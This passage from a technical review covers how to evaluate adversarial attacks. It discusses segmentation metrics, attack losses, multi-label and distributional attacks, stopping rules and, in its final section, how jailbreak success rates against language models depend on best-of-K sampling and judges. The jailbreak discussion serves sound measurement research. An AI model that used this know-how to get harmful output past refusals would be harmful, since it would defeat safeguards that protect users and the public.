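Pooling the counts can also hide the loss of small objects. If a model correctly labels all 10,000 pixels of a bird in one image and misses all 100 pixels of a bird in another, the pooled IoU for birds is 99%. Averaging the two images' own scores gives 50%. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found such a gap on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Under their combined attacks, the smaller of two models that Croce and colleagues had trained had a pooled mIoU of 32.79% but an image-wise mIoU of 13.20%.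 The attacks often removed small objects from the predictions but left large ones in place.

Background pixels distort pixel accuracy in a similar way. They make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation pixels. One model that Halmosi and colleagues trained on SegPGD images kept 46.15% accuracy over whole images but only 9.06% on foreground objects.

The weights should depend on the metric. Equal weights suit pixel accuracy, and weights based on class sizes over the whole data set suit pooled mIoU. For image-wise mIoU, the same bound holds within each image, so the natural weight for a pixel is one over the number of pixels of its class in that image.

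### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Croce and colleagues combine their three losses in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which runs each for 300 steps. For pixel accuracy, the evaluator keeps the worst result for each image. This does not work for pooled mIoU, because the effect of each image's result depends on the results chosen for the others. SEA therefore starts from the single attack with the lowest mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to another attack's result whenever that lowers the pooled mIoU. The selection usually stops changing after five to ten rounds.

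The table shows results for an adversarially trained PASCAL VOC model at an epsilon of 12/255. Without an attack, the model has 92.7% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of about 75%. The CosPGD attack gives more weight to pixels whose output still resembles the original.

| Loss or attack | Accuracy, Croce and colleagues | mIoU, Croce and colleagues | Accuracy, Matyasko and colleagues | mIoU, Matyasko and colleagues |
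|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | – | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 26.4% | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 15.8% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 38.6% | 15.1% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 10.3% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Tsallis, changing q | – | – | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| SEA (three runs) | 28.1% | 5.5% | – | – |

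The balanced loss was less effective than the plain masked loss at lowering accuracy and more effective at lowering mIoU, as its weights would suggest. It had the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of the 18 settings that Croce and colleagues tested. Part of SEA's lead must come from its longer search, since it takes 900 steps in total and each of the others takes 300.

The two CosPGD results differ by 22 percentage points, although the results for the Jensen–Shannon and masked losses are almost the same. The likely cause is a difference in the search method. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and a shrinking budget of twice epsilon for the first 30% of the steps, 1.5 times epsilon for the next 30%, and epsilon for the rest. Matyasko and colleagues used this search for every loss, and CosPGD then beat the Jensen–Shannon loss. Most of CosPGD's apparent weakness in the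 earlier comparison therefore probably came from the search rather than its objective. Cross-entropy remained far behind with the same search, which is better evidence that its weights are the problem.

That conclusion has exceptions. Halmosi and colleagues ran cross-entropy with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value. On one adversarially trained model for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, this attack reduced image-wise mIoU to 23.11%, lower than any of the nine other attacks. The best of the specialised losses from Croce and colleagues reached 25.14%. On a similar model trained with PGD, the order reversed, with 20.66% for cross-entropy and 17.15% for the Jensen–Shannon loss. All ten attacks together reached 21.82% on the first model and 15.86% on the second, so an evaluator gains more from running varied attacks than from picking one loss.

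### Which pixels to attack first

Matyasko and colleagues also tested fixed values of q, and the best value for pixel accuracy depended on the budget. On their PASCAL VOC model, it was 0.5 at an epsilon of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. The same values were best on ADE20K, which has many more classes. At larger budgets, it was more effective to attack pixels that the model classified confidently, presumably because the attack could now change their predicted classes. On Cityscapes, where the budgets were at most 1/255, the best value was −2 or −1.

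The best q also depended on the metric. On the Cityscapes model at 0.25/255, q = −2 gave the lowest accuracy and q = 0 the lowest mIoU.

No fixed value suited every case, so their final attack moves q steadily from −2 to 1, focusing on confident pixels first and ending with ordinary cross-entropy. They chose this range on separate validation images and used it throughout. Of the six attacks they compared in 21 settings, this one had the best average rank on both metrics, although it often led the next attack by less than a point. The comparison left out the balanced loss and SEA, both of which produced a lower mIoU in the table above.

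*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) proposes the opposite order for attacks used in training. The attack begins with pixels that the model classifies correctly but with low confidence, often near the edges of objects, and spreads to more stable ones, with extra weight on the foreground. A model uses a pixel's surroundings to classify it, so errors at the edge of a region may help change the predictions inside it. The Tsallis loss treats each pixel separately and does not directly account for this.

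Attacks without gradients can also have a poor objective. *SegPAR* (2026) studies attacks that build up changes to a small number of pixels and receive a reward for each useful step. The standard reward can be positive when a misclassified pixel returns to its original class or switches to another wrong class, although neither change adds an error. *SegPAR* instead proposes a reward that maps where the prediction differs from the initial one and compares the maps from before and after each step.

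### Many labels on one image

A multi-label classifier decides separately whether each of many labels, such as "person", "car" and "umbrella", applies to an image. Here too, it matters which predictions an attack can change within its budget, and van Thiel of Delft University of Technology based two attacks on this question in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*. Van Thiel measures success in flips, meaning labels whose yes-or-no prediction changes. Flips are a looser measure than errors, because flipping a label that the model had wrong corrects it.

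The baseline attack targets the opposite of every current prediction and lowers the cross-entropy to those targets. If s is the probability the model assigns to a label's original answer, this is the same as raising ln(1 − s), which is Mianjy and Arora's reflected loss applied to each label. The loss puts a weight of s on the label's logit, so labels that have already flipped get little weight, unlike wrong pixels under ordinary cross-entropy. But all confident labels get a weight close to 1, including those that the budget cannot flip. In one example with 80 labels, the attack left 14 with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold.

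A linear loss, which lowers the sum of the probabilities s, has a weight of s(1 − s), like the sigmoid loss for financial networks, and so favours labels near the threshold. Van Thiel found that it flipped more labels than cross-entropy at small budgets and fewer at large ones. SLAM (Smart Loss-function for Attacks on Multi-label models) mixes the two:

SLAM loss = rc · cross-entropy + (1 − rc) · linear loss.

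Here r is the share of labels the attacker expects to flip, and c, set to 0.5, limits the influence of cross-entropy. To estimate r, van Thiel ran trial attacks at increasing budgets and fitted a curve to the number of flips. If the attacker expects to flip a quarter of the labels, a label with s = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.29 and a label with s = 0.99 gets 0.13. If the attacker expects to flip them all, the weights are 0.42 and 0.50, so the more confident label takes priority.

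CLASS (Classification Landscape Attentive Subset Selection) keeps cross-entropy but applies it only to chosen labels:

1. Estimate the number of flips the budget allows and divide it by 0.6, because in trials the best number of flips was about 60% of the number of targets.
2. Score candidate labels by how close they are to the threshold and, optionally, by how strongly they move together with the labels already chosen.
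3. Build the set one label at a time, looking several choices ahead.
4. Attack only the labels in the set.

The next table gives the average number of flips over 100 images. ASL and Query2Label are classifiers, and MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE are photo collections with 80 and 81 labels. Epsilon is in colour levels out of 255. The CLASS results use only closeness to the threshold.

| Classifier and data | Epsilon | All labels, cross-entropy | SLAM | CLASS |
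|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 0.26 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| ASL, MS-COCO | 1.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 3.1 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 2.8 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 3.6 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 22.3 |

The first row has the largest gain, 131% for CLASS. A randomly chosen set of the same size produced only 4.5 flips, so the choice of labels mattered more than their number. But the budget in that row is about a quarter of one colour level, so rounding to whole levels would erase the change. At 1.5 levels on the same model, the gain was 6%. SLAM's gain of about 60% on Query2Label with NUS-WIDE is more useful, because a change of 2.8 levels mostly survives rounding.

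In the last row, CLASS did worse than attacking every label. On that model, a label's confidence had almost no correlation with how easily an attack could flip it, so the scores were of little use for choosing targets. CLASS also fixes its targets at the start, while SLAM updates its weights as the labels' confidences change. The option to use correlations between labels clearly helped only for Query2Label on MS-COCO.

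### When the limit is an average over the data set

In a distributional attack, the budget limits the average change over a whole data set, so the attacker can leave one image alone and change another more. Le and colleagues study limits of the form

average of (distance moved)^k ≤ epsilon^k.

The exponent k determines how much of the budget large changes use. With k = 1, the constraint limits the average distance the images move. With k = 2, moving one image twice as far uses four times as much of the budget. As k approaches infinity, the constraint becomes the usual separate epsilon for each image. Researchers call the general form a Wasserstein constraint, after a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another.

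If the attacker knows how far each image is from its nearest error, it only has to decide how to divide the budget. Suppose the nearest errors for five images are 2, 6, 8, 12 and 20 colour levels away, epsilon is 8, and the exponent is 2. The total allowance is then 5 × 8² = 320.

| Distance to nearest error | Cost of an error | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 36 | 100% |
| 8 | 64 | 100% |
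| 12 | 144 | 100% |
| 20 | 400 | 18% |

The first four errors use 248 of the budget, which leaves 72, or 18% of what the fifth requires. The attacker can use the 72 by presenting the altered fifth image 18% of the time. The error rate is then 4.18/5, or 83.6%, compared with 60% if each image had its own limit of 8.

This is the same plan as in graph attacks, which spends the budget first where each error requires the least of it. It is exactly optimal here because altering one image has no effect on the others. This is a fractional knapsack problem. It also appears in segmentation, where *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses it to calculate a guaranteed bound on the worst IoU an attacker can cause for one class. The calculation takes 38 seconds for the pedestrian class on the whole Cityscapes test set.

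In practice, the attacker does not know the nearest errors, so Le and colleagues split the attack into two stages.

The first stage looks for nearby errors. For each correctly classified image, it takes the incorrect classes with the highest logits (three on CIFAR-10) and follows the gradient of each one's logit minus the true class's logit. It takes up to 16 steps of a quarter of epsilon, without projecting back. When a step produces an error, the algorithm repeatedly halves the gap between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one. It keeps the closest error found across all these classes.

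The second stage divides each image's probability between the original and its altered versions. With N images, a linear program chooses weights w to maximise the total weight on errors, subject to two conditions:

- The weights for each image add up to 1/N.
- The sum of w · (distance)^k over all versions is at most epsilon^k.

The optimal solution splits at most one image. The first stage still needs a smooth loss to guide its search, but the second only chooses among known points, so it can maximise the error count directly.

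Le and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% accuracy, at an epsilon of 8/255. They also applied its second stage to images from other attacks. Wasserstein PGD is an earlier attack designed for average limits, and the minimum-margin attack optimises the margin. The table shows the network's accuracy after each attack.

| Source of the altered images | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Separate limit for each image |
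|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby-error search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% |
| Wasserstein PGD | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 19.97% | 36.42% | 58.39% |
| APGD, DLR | 24.80% | 40.59% | 57.58% |

At exponent 2, Wasserstein PGD used directly left accuracy at 46.71%, with one altered version of each image and no second stage. Adding the second stage reduced this to 31.42%, and the nearby-error search reduced it to 25.19%. Better division of the budget explains only part of the 15-point drop from the second stage, because the two-stage version could also choose from images made at four times epsilon and from errors that halving had moved closer to the original. Adding those closer errors lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points across four attacks and three data sets.

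AutoAttack was the strongest attack when each image had its own limit, but only the fourth strongest at exponent 2. With separate limits, an error counts the same whether it is close to the original image or at the edge of the allowed set. Distant errors use more of the budget when the limit is an average, so an attack has to find errors that are close as well as numerous. The nearby-error search did this in about four minutes, compared with 104 minutes for AutoAttack.

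The figures of 25.19% and 55.54% are for different threats, so the lower one is not evidence that AutoAttack overestimated robustness. The average limit lets the search change some images by up to 32/255, four times the usual epsilon. This limit suits an evaluator who cares about the total change across a data set, but it is too loose if every altered image has to look unchanged.

Le and colleagues used 18 models to compare the nearby-error search with every attack in the table except AutoAttack. At exponent 2, the search left the lowest accuracy on all 18 models. At exponent 1, the minimum-margin attack was slightly stronger on CIFAR-100, leaving an average accuracy of 2.43% compared with 2.80% for the search.

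## How much budget to spend and when to stop

After choosing a metric and an attack objective, an evaluator still has to decide how large a budget to use. Increasing epsilon, the shared budget or the search length eventually brings diminishing returns, but for different reasons, so each needs its own stopping rule.

### Raising epsilon

When each input has its own budget, a successful change exists exactly when the input's nearest error is at most epsilon away. The error rate at epsilon is therefore the share of inputs whose nearest error is within that distance, counting inputs that are already wrong as distance zero. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting the error rate as a function of epsilon, because any single epsilon is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

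Raising epsilon from 4 to 8 colour levels lets an attack cause errors on inputs whose nearest error is between 4 and 8 levels away, so the number of added errors depends on how many inputs fall in that range. Suppose the model is a two-class linear classifier, each level of change lowers the margin by 1, and the nearest errors for ten inputs are 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 11 levels away.

| Epsilon | Error rate | Added errors | Mean cross-entropy |
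|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0.01 |
| 4 | 10% | 1 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 80% | 7 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 100% | 2 | 5.14 |
| 16 | 100% | 0 | 9.10 |

Each additional level of epsilon adds more errors than the last at first, then fewer, until the model gets every input wrong at 11 levels. The loss rises fastest over the last four levels, which add no errors.

Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme case where every point lies at a straight-line distance of 1 from a curved boundary. If epsilon limits straight-line distance, the error rate stays at zero until epsilon reaches 1, then jumps to 100%. If epsilon limits the change to each coordinate instead, the same points lie at different distances from the boundary, and the error rate climbs in steps. For a linear classifier, switching between these limits only stretches the plot of error rate against epsilon along the epsilon axis.

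Trained models give smoother curves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 image models with 100 steps of PGD at five values of epsilon. The median share of initially correct images that stayed correct was 56.1% at 0.25 colour levels, 33.9% at 0.375, 17.8% at 0.5, 4.7% at 0.75 and 1.3% at 1. The share fell by about 18 points per tenth of a level between the first two values, but by little more than one point per tenth between the last two.

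Attacks on single graph nodes can show the same decline in gains as the budget grows. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), the error rate of a GCN on a large citation graph was 36.7% with a budget of 1, and 48.7%, 56.0%, 57.3% and 58.7% with budgets of 2 to 5. These budgets evidently apply to each target separately, since one change could hardly flip a third of the targets.

Epsilon should come from the threat model, so a flattening curve is no reason to choose a smaller one. But flattening does make comparisons between models uninformative, because nearly every model fails at the larger budgets. The models' ranking can also depend on epsilon. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the limit on straight-line distance varied. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least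 two places. Only one pair of curves crossed above the standard epsilon, so most of that reordering probably happens at smaller budgets.

To rank models without choosing an epsilon, Scionis and colleagues use the area under the robust accuracy curve, which equals the average distance to the nearest error. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model whose distance on each input is the largest of any model in the comparison. The two models compared earlier, with distances of 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, score 77% and 90%. The first model still has higher robust accuracy at 7/255, so the score does not replace the curve.

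### Enlarging a shared budget

In the six-node graph example, the nodes take 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 changes to flip. An attacker who starts with the easiest nodes needs these totals.

| Errors | Total changes needed | Cost of the latest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 8 |

The first seven changes cause four errors and the next thirteen cause two. Unlike the number of errors gained per unit of epsilon, the number gained per change cannot rise before it falls, because the attacker chooses the order and first causes the errors that need the fewest changes.

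When the attacker must flip whole nodes, however, the curve rises in steps. The third change adds no error but the fourth does, so an evaluator who stopped as soon as a change added no error would report two errors out of six. Budgets should grow in increments large enough to cause at least one more error.

The steps in the curve disappear if the attacker can make an altered image appear only part of the time, as in the distributional attacks of the last section. Half the budget needed for an error then produces half an error on average. The best achievable curve joins the points in the table with straight lines and is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more errors on average than the one before.

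Mixing two plans shows why this holds in general. The best plan for a budget of 4 causes three errors, and the best plan for a budget of 12 causes five. Following each plan half the time uses 8 units of budget and causes four errors on average. The best plan for a budget of 8 must therefore cause at least four errors on average, and here it causes 4.2. The same argument works for any two budgets, even if one change affects several predictions, as long as the limit applies to the average budget used.

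Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use a formula that also gives a ceiling on the number of errors. In terms of the nodes, let t be a price per unit of budget. An error that costs c counts as 1, which is never more than tc + max(0, 1 − tc). Adding this up over all the errors gives:

errors ≤ t · budget + sum over all nodes of max(0, 1 − tc).

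For a budget of 7 and a multiplier of 1/3, the right-hand side is 7/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 4, so no plan can cause more than four errors. Each multiplier gives an upper bound that is linear in the budget. The best achievable curve is the minimum of these bounds at every budget, so it is concave, as the minimum of a set of straight lines always is.

When large moves use up disproportionately more of the allowance, the shape of the error-rate curve depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Under the limits that Le and colleagues study, the total allowance grows with epsilon to the power k, so the curve is concave when plotted against epsilon to the power k, but not necessarily when plotted against epsilon. In the earlier example with five images and k = 2, the nearest error is 2 levels away. An epsilon of 0.4 gives an error rate of 4%, and an epsilon of 0.8 gives 16%, so the second 0.4 adds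 three times as much as the first.

Returns can also rise on a graph when the attacker makes whole changes that overlap, as in the earlier example where two changes together flip three neighbours. Ma and colleagues, who added noise to the features of chosen nodes, prove that returns approximately diminish under two conditions. Groups of attacked nodes that flip one target must tend to flip others too, and the noise must be strong enough that attacking just one node in the group would usually have been enough.

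Their greedy correction avoids attacking nodes with overlapping effects, which makes a large difference at a fixed budget. On the Citeseer citation graph, attacking 1% of the nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 75.1% to 69.9% without the correction and to 65.1% with it. As the noise grew stronger, the corrected attack caused the most errors of the methods they compared but raised the loss the least.

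### Ten steps against two hundred

Further searching yields less once the search has found most of the errors it can reach, and this can take far longer on one model than on another.

Huang and colleagues measured how much this can distort a comparison, using 42 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear layer on top of it to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. The attacker could change each image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

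They ran PGD with 10 steps and then with 200, using two step sizes and five starts for each. The time spent on the attacks rose from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. (The main text gives these as totals for all the encoders and an appendix as a range per encoder, but the longer attack takes about 19 times as long on either reading.)

ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its initially correct predictions under a 10-step attack but 8.4% under a 200-step attack. The same increase in steps lowered this percentage by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

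The survival rate at 10 steps had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A measure that Huang and colleagues call drift, which uses only the margins from the 10-step attack, a one-step attack and the first gradient, had a correlation of +0.811.

### Slack, shortfall and drift

Drift is one of three coordinates that Huang and colleagues compute for each correctly classified image. All three use the margin between the true class and its strongest rival on the unaltered image, and that rival stays fixed throughout the attack. Let M be this margin before the attack and L the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts within the budget. Let D₁ be the drop that one full-size step achieves, and D the largest drop that either PGD or that single step achieves.

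- Slack, M / L, is the original margin in units of the predicted drop.
- Shortfall, (L − D₁) / L, is the part of the predicted drop that the single step fails to deliver.
- Drift, (D − D₁) / L, is the extra drop that PGD finds beyond the single step.

Dividing by L removes the scale of the logits, so models with large and small logits are comparable. The final margin, M − D, divided by L is then

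slack + shortfall − 1 − drift,

and the image survives if this number is positive.

For example, an image might have a margin of 2.4 and a predicted drop of 2.0. One step lowers the margin by 0.4, and ten steps of PGD lower it by 2.0. The slack is 2.4 / 2.0 = 1.2, the shortfall is (2.0 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.8, and the drift is also (2.0 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.8, where the first 2.0 is now the PGD drop. The sum is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. If 200 steps lower the margin by 2.6, the drift rises to 1.1, the sum falls to −0.1, and the image is misclassified.

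A second image might have the same starting margin, predicted drop and ten-step margin of 0.4, but a one-step drop of 1.8. Its shortfall and drift would both be 0.1. One step along the first gradient would achieve nearly all of the drop that PGD found, whereas most of the drop on the first image came from directions outside the first gradient. A longer search is therefore less likely to lower the margin further on the second image.

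The data support this reading. One comparison used only 30 images, which a single encoder classified with similar slack and similar differences between drift and shortfall. Among these, 91.7% of the images with low drift and low shortfall survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those where both were high. A larger comparison covered five encoders and images that had already survived 200 steps. Continuing the attack to 500 steps broke 79 of the 283 images with high drift and high shortfall, but none of the 478 where both were low.

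Dividing by L also mattered. The extra drop's rank correlation with the later loss of survival was +0.580 without any division and +0.488 when divided by the original margin.

### Using drift, and its limits

Drift is useful for deciding which models need the long attack. If an evaluator can run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders, the 11 with the highest drift are all among the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Of the 11 with the highest 10-step survival, five are among those 17, about as many as a random choice would find. The final comparison should still use results from the long attack, because drift predicts which encoders lose more points but not their true survival rates.

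The correlation was +0.882 on 11 further encoders and +0.819 with a limit on each pixel value. But many of the encoders belong to the same families, and when Huang and colleagues allowed for that, the 95% interval for the main correlation ran from +0.423 to +0.945.

The encoders in the main study also were not trained against attacks. Huang and colleagues tested four robust encoders separately, and none lost any survival between 10 and 200 steps at this budget. These encoders had so much slack that the test is weak evidence about whether drift would help at the larger budgets normally used for such models.

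The budgets were small because most ordinary encoders fail at larger ones. The main test with a per-pixel limit allowed each value to change by at most 0.375 colour levels, which rounding to whole levels would erase. At a limit of one full level, median survival under a 10-step attack was only 6.2%, and the correlation fell to +0.388.

Fixing the rival class is another simplification. If an attack on a cat picture pushes only towards "dog" but the model ends up choosing "truck", the picture still counts as surviving. Choosing the rival again at each altered image gave a correlation of +0.797, so the simplification hardly affects the ranking. Survival also collapses without a fixed rival. Under ordinary APGD with cross-entropy, one encoder's survival fell from 55.5% at 10 steps to 28.0% at 100.

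Low drift doesn't guarantee robustness, either. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the Swin-B encoder in two ways. Training it to behave more linearly around each image cut median drift by 1.02 but also cut slack by 0.60, and survival at 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points. The second method cut drift by 0.54 but preserved slack, and survival rose by 25.7 points.

### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

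A loss curve can level off before the attack has converged, though evaluators often take it as a sign of convergence. The loss may be flat because rounding has erased the gradient, as on the ballot classifiers, or because the search is stuck. It can also look flat while errors are still appearing. In a two-class problem, an image whose true-class probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes an error but adds 0.04 to the total loss. If 30 out of 1,000 images do this, robust accuracy falls by three points while the mean loss rises by 0.0012, which would be invisible on most plots.

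A rising loss is also an unreliable sign of progress, since Geisler and colleagues saw it climb while a graph attack was causing fewer errors. Plotting errors avoids both problems, but a flat error curve shows only that one search has stopped finding more errors, and a different search might still find some. In the earlier example with a radius of 0.8, even a perfect search on cross-entropy finds no errors. On Le and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by a further 4.7 points, so an evaluator who stopped when the cross-entropy attack stopped improving would have overstated robustness by at least that much.

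Even for one objective, a short plateau is weak evidence that the attack has converged. ViT-B/16's survival fell from 61.2% at 10 steps to 17.4% at 50 and 8.3% at 200 on one selection of images, and from 8.2% at 200 to 5.9% at 500 on another. Going from 200 steps to 210 would probably have shown almost no change, so doubling the number of steps is a more demanding test than adding a few. APGD also reduces its step size at set points in the run, so a plateau can end at the next reduction.

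### When to stop

A better rule is to stop once adding steps, adding restarts and trying a second loss have each produced almost no new errors. The invented log below shows why all three checks are necessary. It covers 1,000 images, 900 of which the model classifies correctly before any attack.

| Added effort | New errors | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 10 steps | 380 | 52.0% |
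| Cross-entropy, 100 steps | 45 | 47.5% |
| Cross-entropy, 200 steps | 2 | 47.3% |
| Cross-entropy, five restarts | 5 | 46.8% |
| Targeted margin loss, 100 steps | 31 | 43.7% |
| Targeted margin loss, 200 steps | 1 | 43.6% |
| Targeted margin loss, five restarts | 1 | 43.5% |

Adding steps and restarts was finding almost no new errors, but the second loss found 31 more. After a gain like that, the evaluator should test more steps and restarts with the new loss, as in the last two rows. The second loss should reward something different from the first. With only two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss reward the same thing, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be with many classes.

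The log marks an image as broken once any attack has broken it, so later attacks need to run only on the unbroken images, which saves much of the computation. This works for a single epsilon, but an evaluator who wants the whole curve of error rate against epsilon must keep attacking the broken images too, because finding an adversarial example closer to the original would raise the error rate at smaller epsilons.

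How few new errors count as "almost none" depends on the claim. If two models are half a percentage point apart on 1,000 images, five more errors on the model with fewer errors would close the gap, so the attack should continue if the latest round still found five. Finding none also leaves some uncertainty. Huang and colleagues report that none of 478 images broke at 500 steps, with a 95% interval that reaches 0.77%. That interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling the images, but not for errors that only a different attack would find.

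Scionis and colleagues' experiments suggest that extra queries add little once the first runs are reasonably long. The researchers built sets of attacks by repeatedly adding computation wherever it brought the largest improvement per query, then scored each set by how close its curve came to the best result from their whole pool of attacks. With a limit on straight-line distance, the average score on 13 new models was 98.8% at 4,000 queries, 99.4% at 8,000 and 99.6% at 12,000.

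With a limit on each pixel value, 6,900 of the last 8,000 queries went to random restarts, 800 to a first run of another attack, 200 to lengthening an existing first run, and 100 to targeted runs. The first APGD runs stayed at 700 queries, or about 350 steps. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, where the large losses appeared when the search grew from 10 steps to 200. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the runs until doubling them finds little more, and then to use the remaining queries for variety, such as random restarts and other attacks.

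In a comparison, the attack on each model should run until it meets the same stopping rule, which may take more steps for some models than for others. Attacking both ViT-B/16 and DINO ViT-S/16 for ten steps overstates ViT-B/16's robustness by more than 50 points and DINO ViT-S/16's by at least two.

The results should include a plot of errors against search effort at the epsilon used in the main claim. Loss can appear on this plot, but only as a second line. The results should also include a plot of robust accuracy against epsilon, and Carlini and colleagues advise increasing epsilon until accuracy reaches zero. For a shared budget, the matching plot shows errors against the total allowance.

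One run of a smallest-change attack, such as FAB, is enough to draw the whole curve. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB. Smallest-change attacks can miss errors closer to the original input, so it is worth also running a strong fixed-epsilon attack at the epsilon of the main claim. On three of the 13 new models, when the change to each pixel value was limited, AutoAttack's curve was closer to the best known result than the curve from Scionis and colleagues' 12,000-query set.

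## Language models: when a judge decides what counts as success

An altered image fools a classifier if the highest logit belongs to a class other than the true one. A language model produces text, and no logit determines whether that text is harmful. In a jailbreak, an attacker gets the model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker searches for a jailbreak using one proxy for harm, but the published result relies on another, a judge's verdict. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or a second language model.

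An attack can make a compliant-sounding opening more likely without making the answer harmful. The loss on that opening can therefore diverge from the judge's verdict, as cross-entropy can from the error rate. The judge can also be wrong about whether an attack succeeded, whereas for a test image the label normally settles this.

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds according to the judge. This rate depends on its denominator, as it does for images, and also on how many responses the attacker may collect for each request.

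### One response against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model. The first attack collected 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The second collected only one per request.

Suppose each response to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and all K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

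1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 0.01 and K is 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 0.98. An attack that works once in a hundred tries can therefore score above 0.89 when it gets 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the second attack 392 tries, using the versions of each prompt that its search had already produced.

The formula applies to a single request, and using it with p averaged over many requests can give a very wrong answer. The two models below have the same one-try success rate.

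| Model | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request in five always succeeds, the rest never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Every request succeeds with probability 0.2 | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Llama 2 13B Chat. The one-try rate stayed around 0.2 under nearly all the sampling settings they tried. But the best-of-49 rate rose under settings that made responses more varied, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

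*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for differences between requests by treating each request's per-attempt success probability, p, as a draw from a Beta distribution. For example, p might have the density 99(1 − p)⁹⁸, whose mean is 0.01. The probability that all K attempts fail, (1 − p)^K, then averages 99/(99 + K) across requests, so the expected best-of-392 success rate is 392/491, or about 0.80. If every request had a p of exactly 0.01, the rate would be 0.98.

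Best-of-K suits an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if all K attempts succeed, which has probability p^K. If p is 0.9 and K is 10, this stricter rate is 35%, while the best-of-ten rate is almost 100%. The stricter rate suits an evaluator who wants to know whether an attack works reliably.

### Asking the same question again

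If extra tries alone raise the success rate, an attack has to beat the unmodified request given the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, using 160 requests from a published study of 17 attacks. They sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request and found a best-of-50 success rate of 0.83. In the original study, the strongest attack scored 0.88 on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is little evidence that the strongest attack beat the baseline.

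The 0.83 figure also overstates how often the model gave harmful answers, because many of the requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the relevant usage policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, arguably break it for seven, and clearly not break it for two.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 50 requests and three judges. The first judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a trained classifier, and the third is a language model that rates how specific and convincing a response is. With one response per request, the success rate on Llama 2 7B was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under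 the language model. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated a rate of about 42%.

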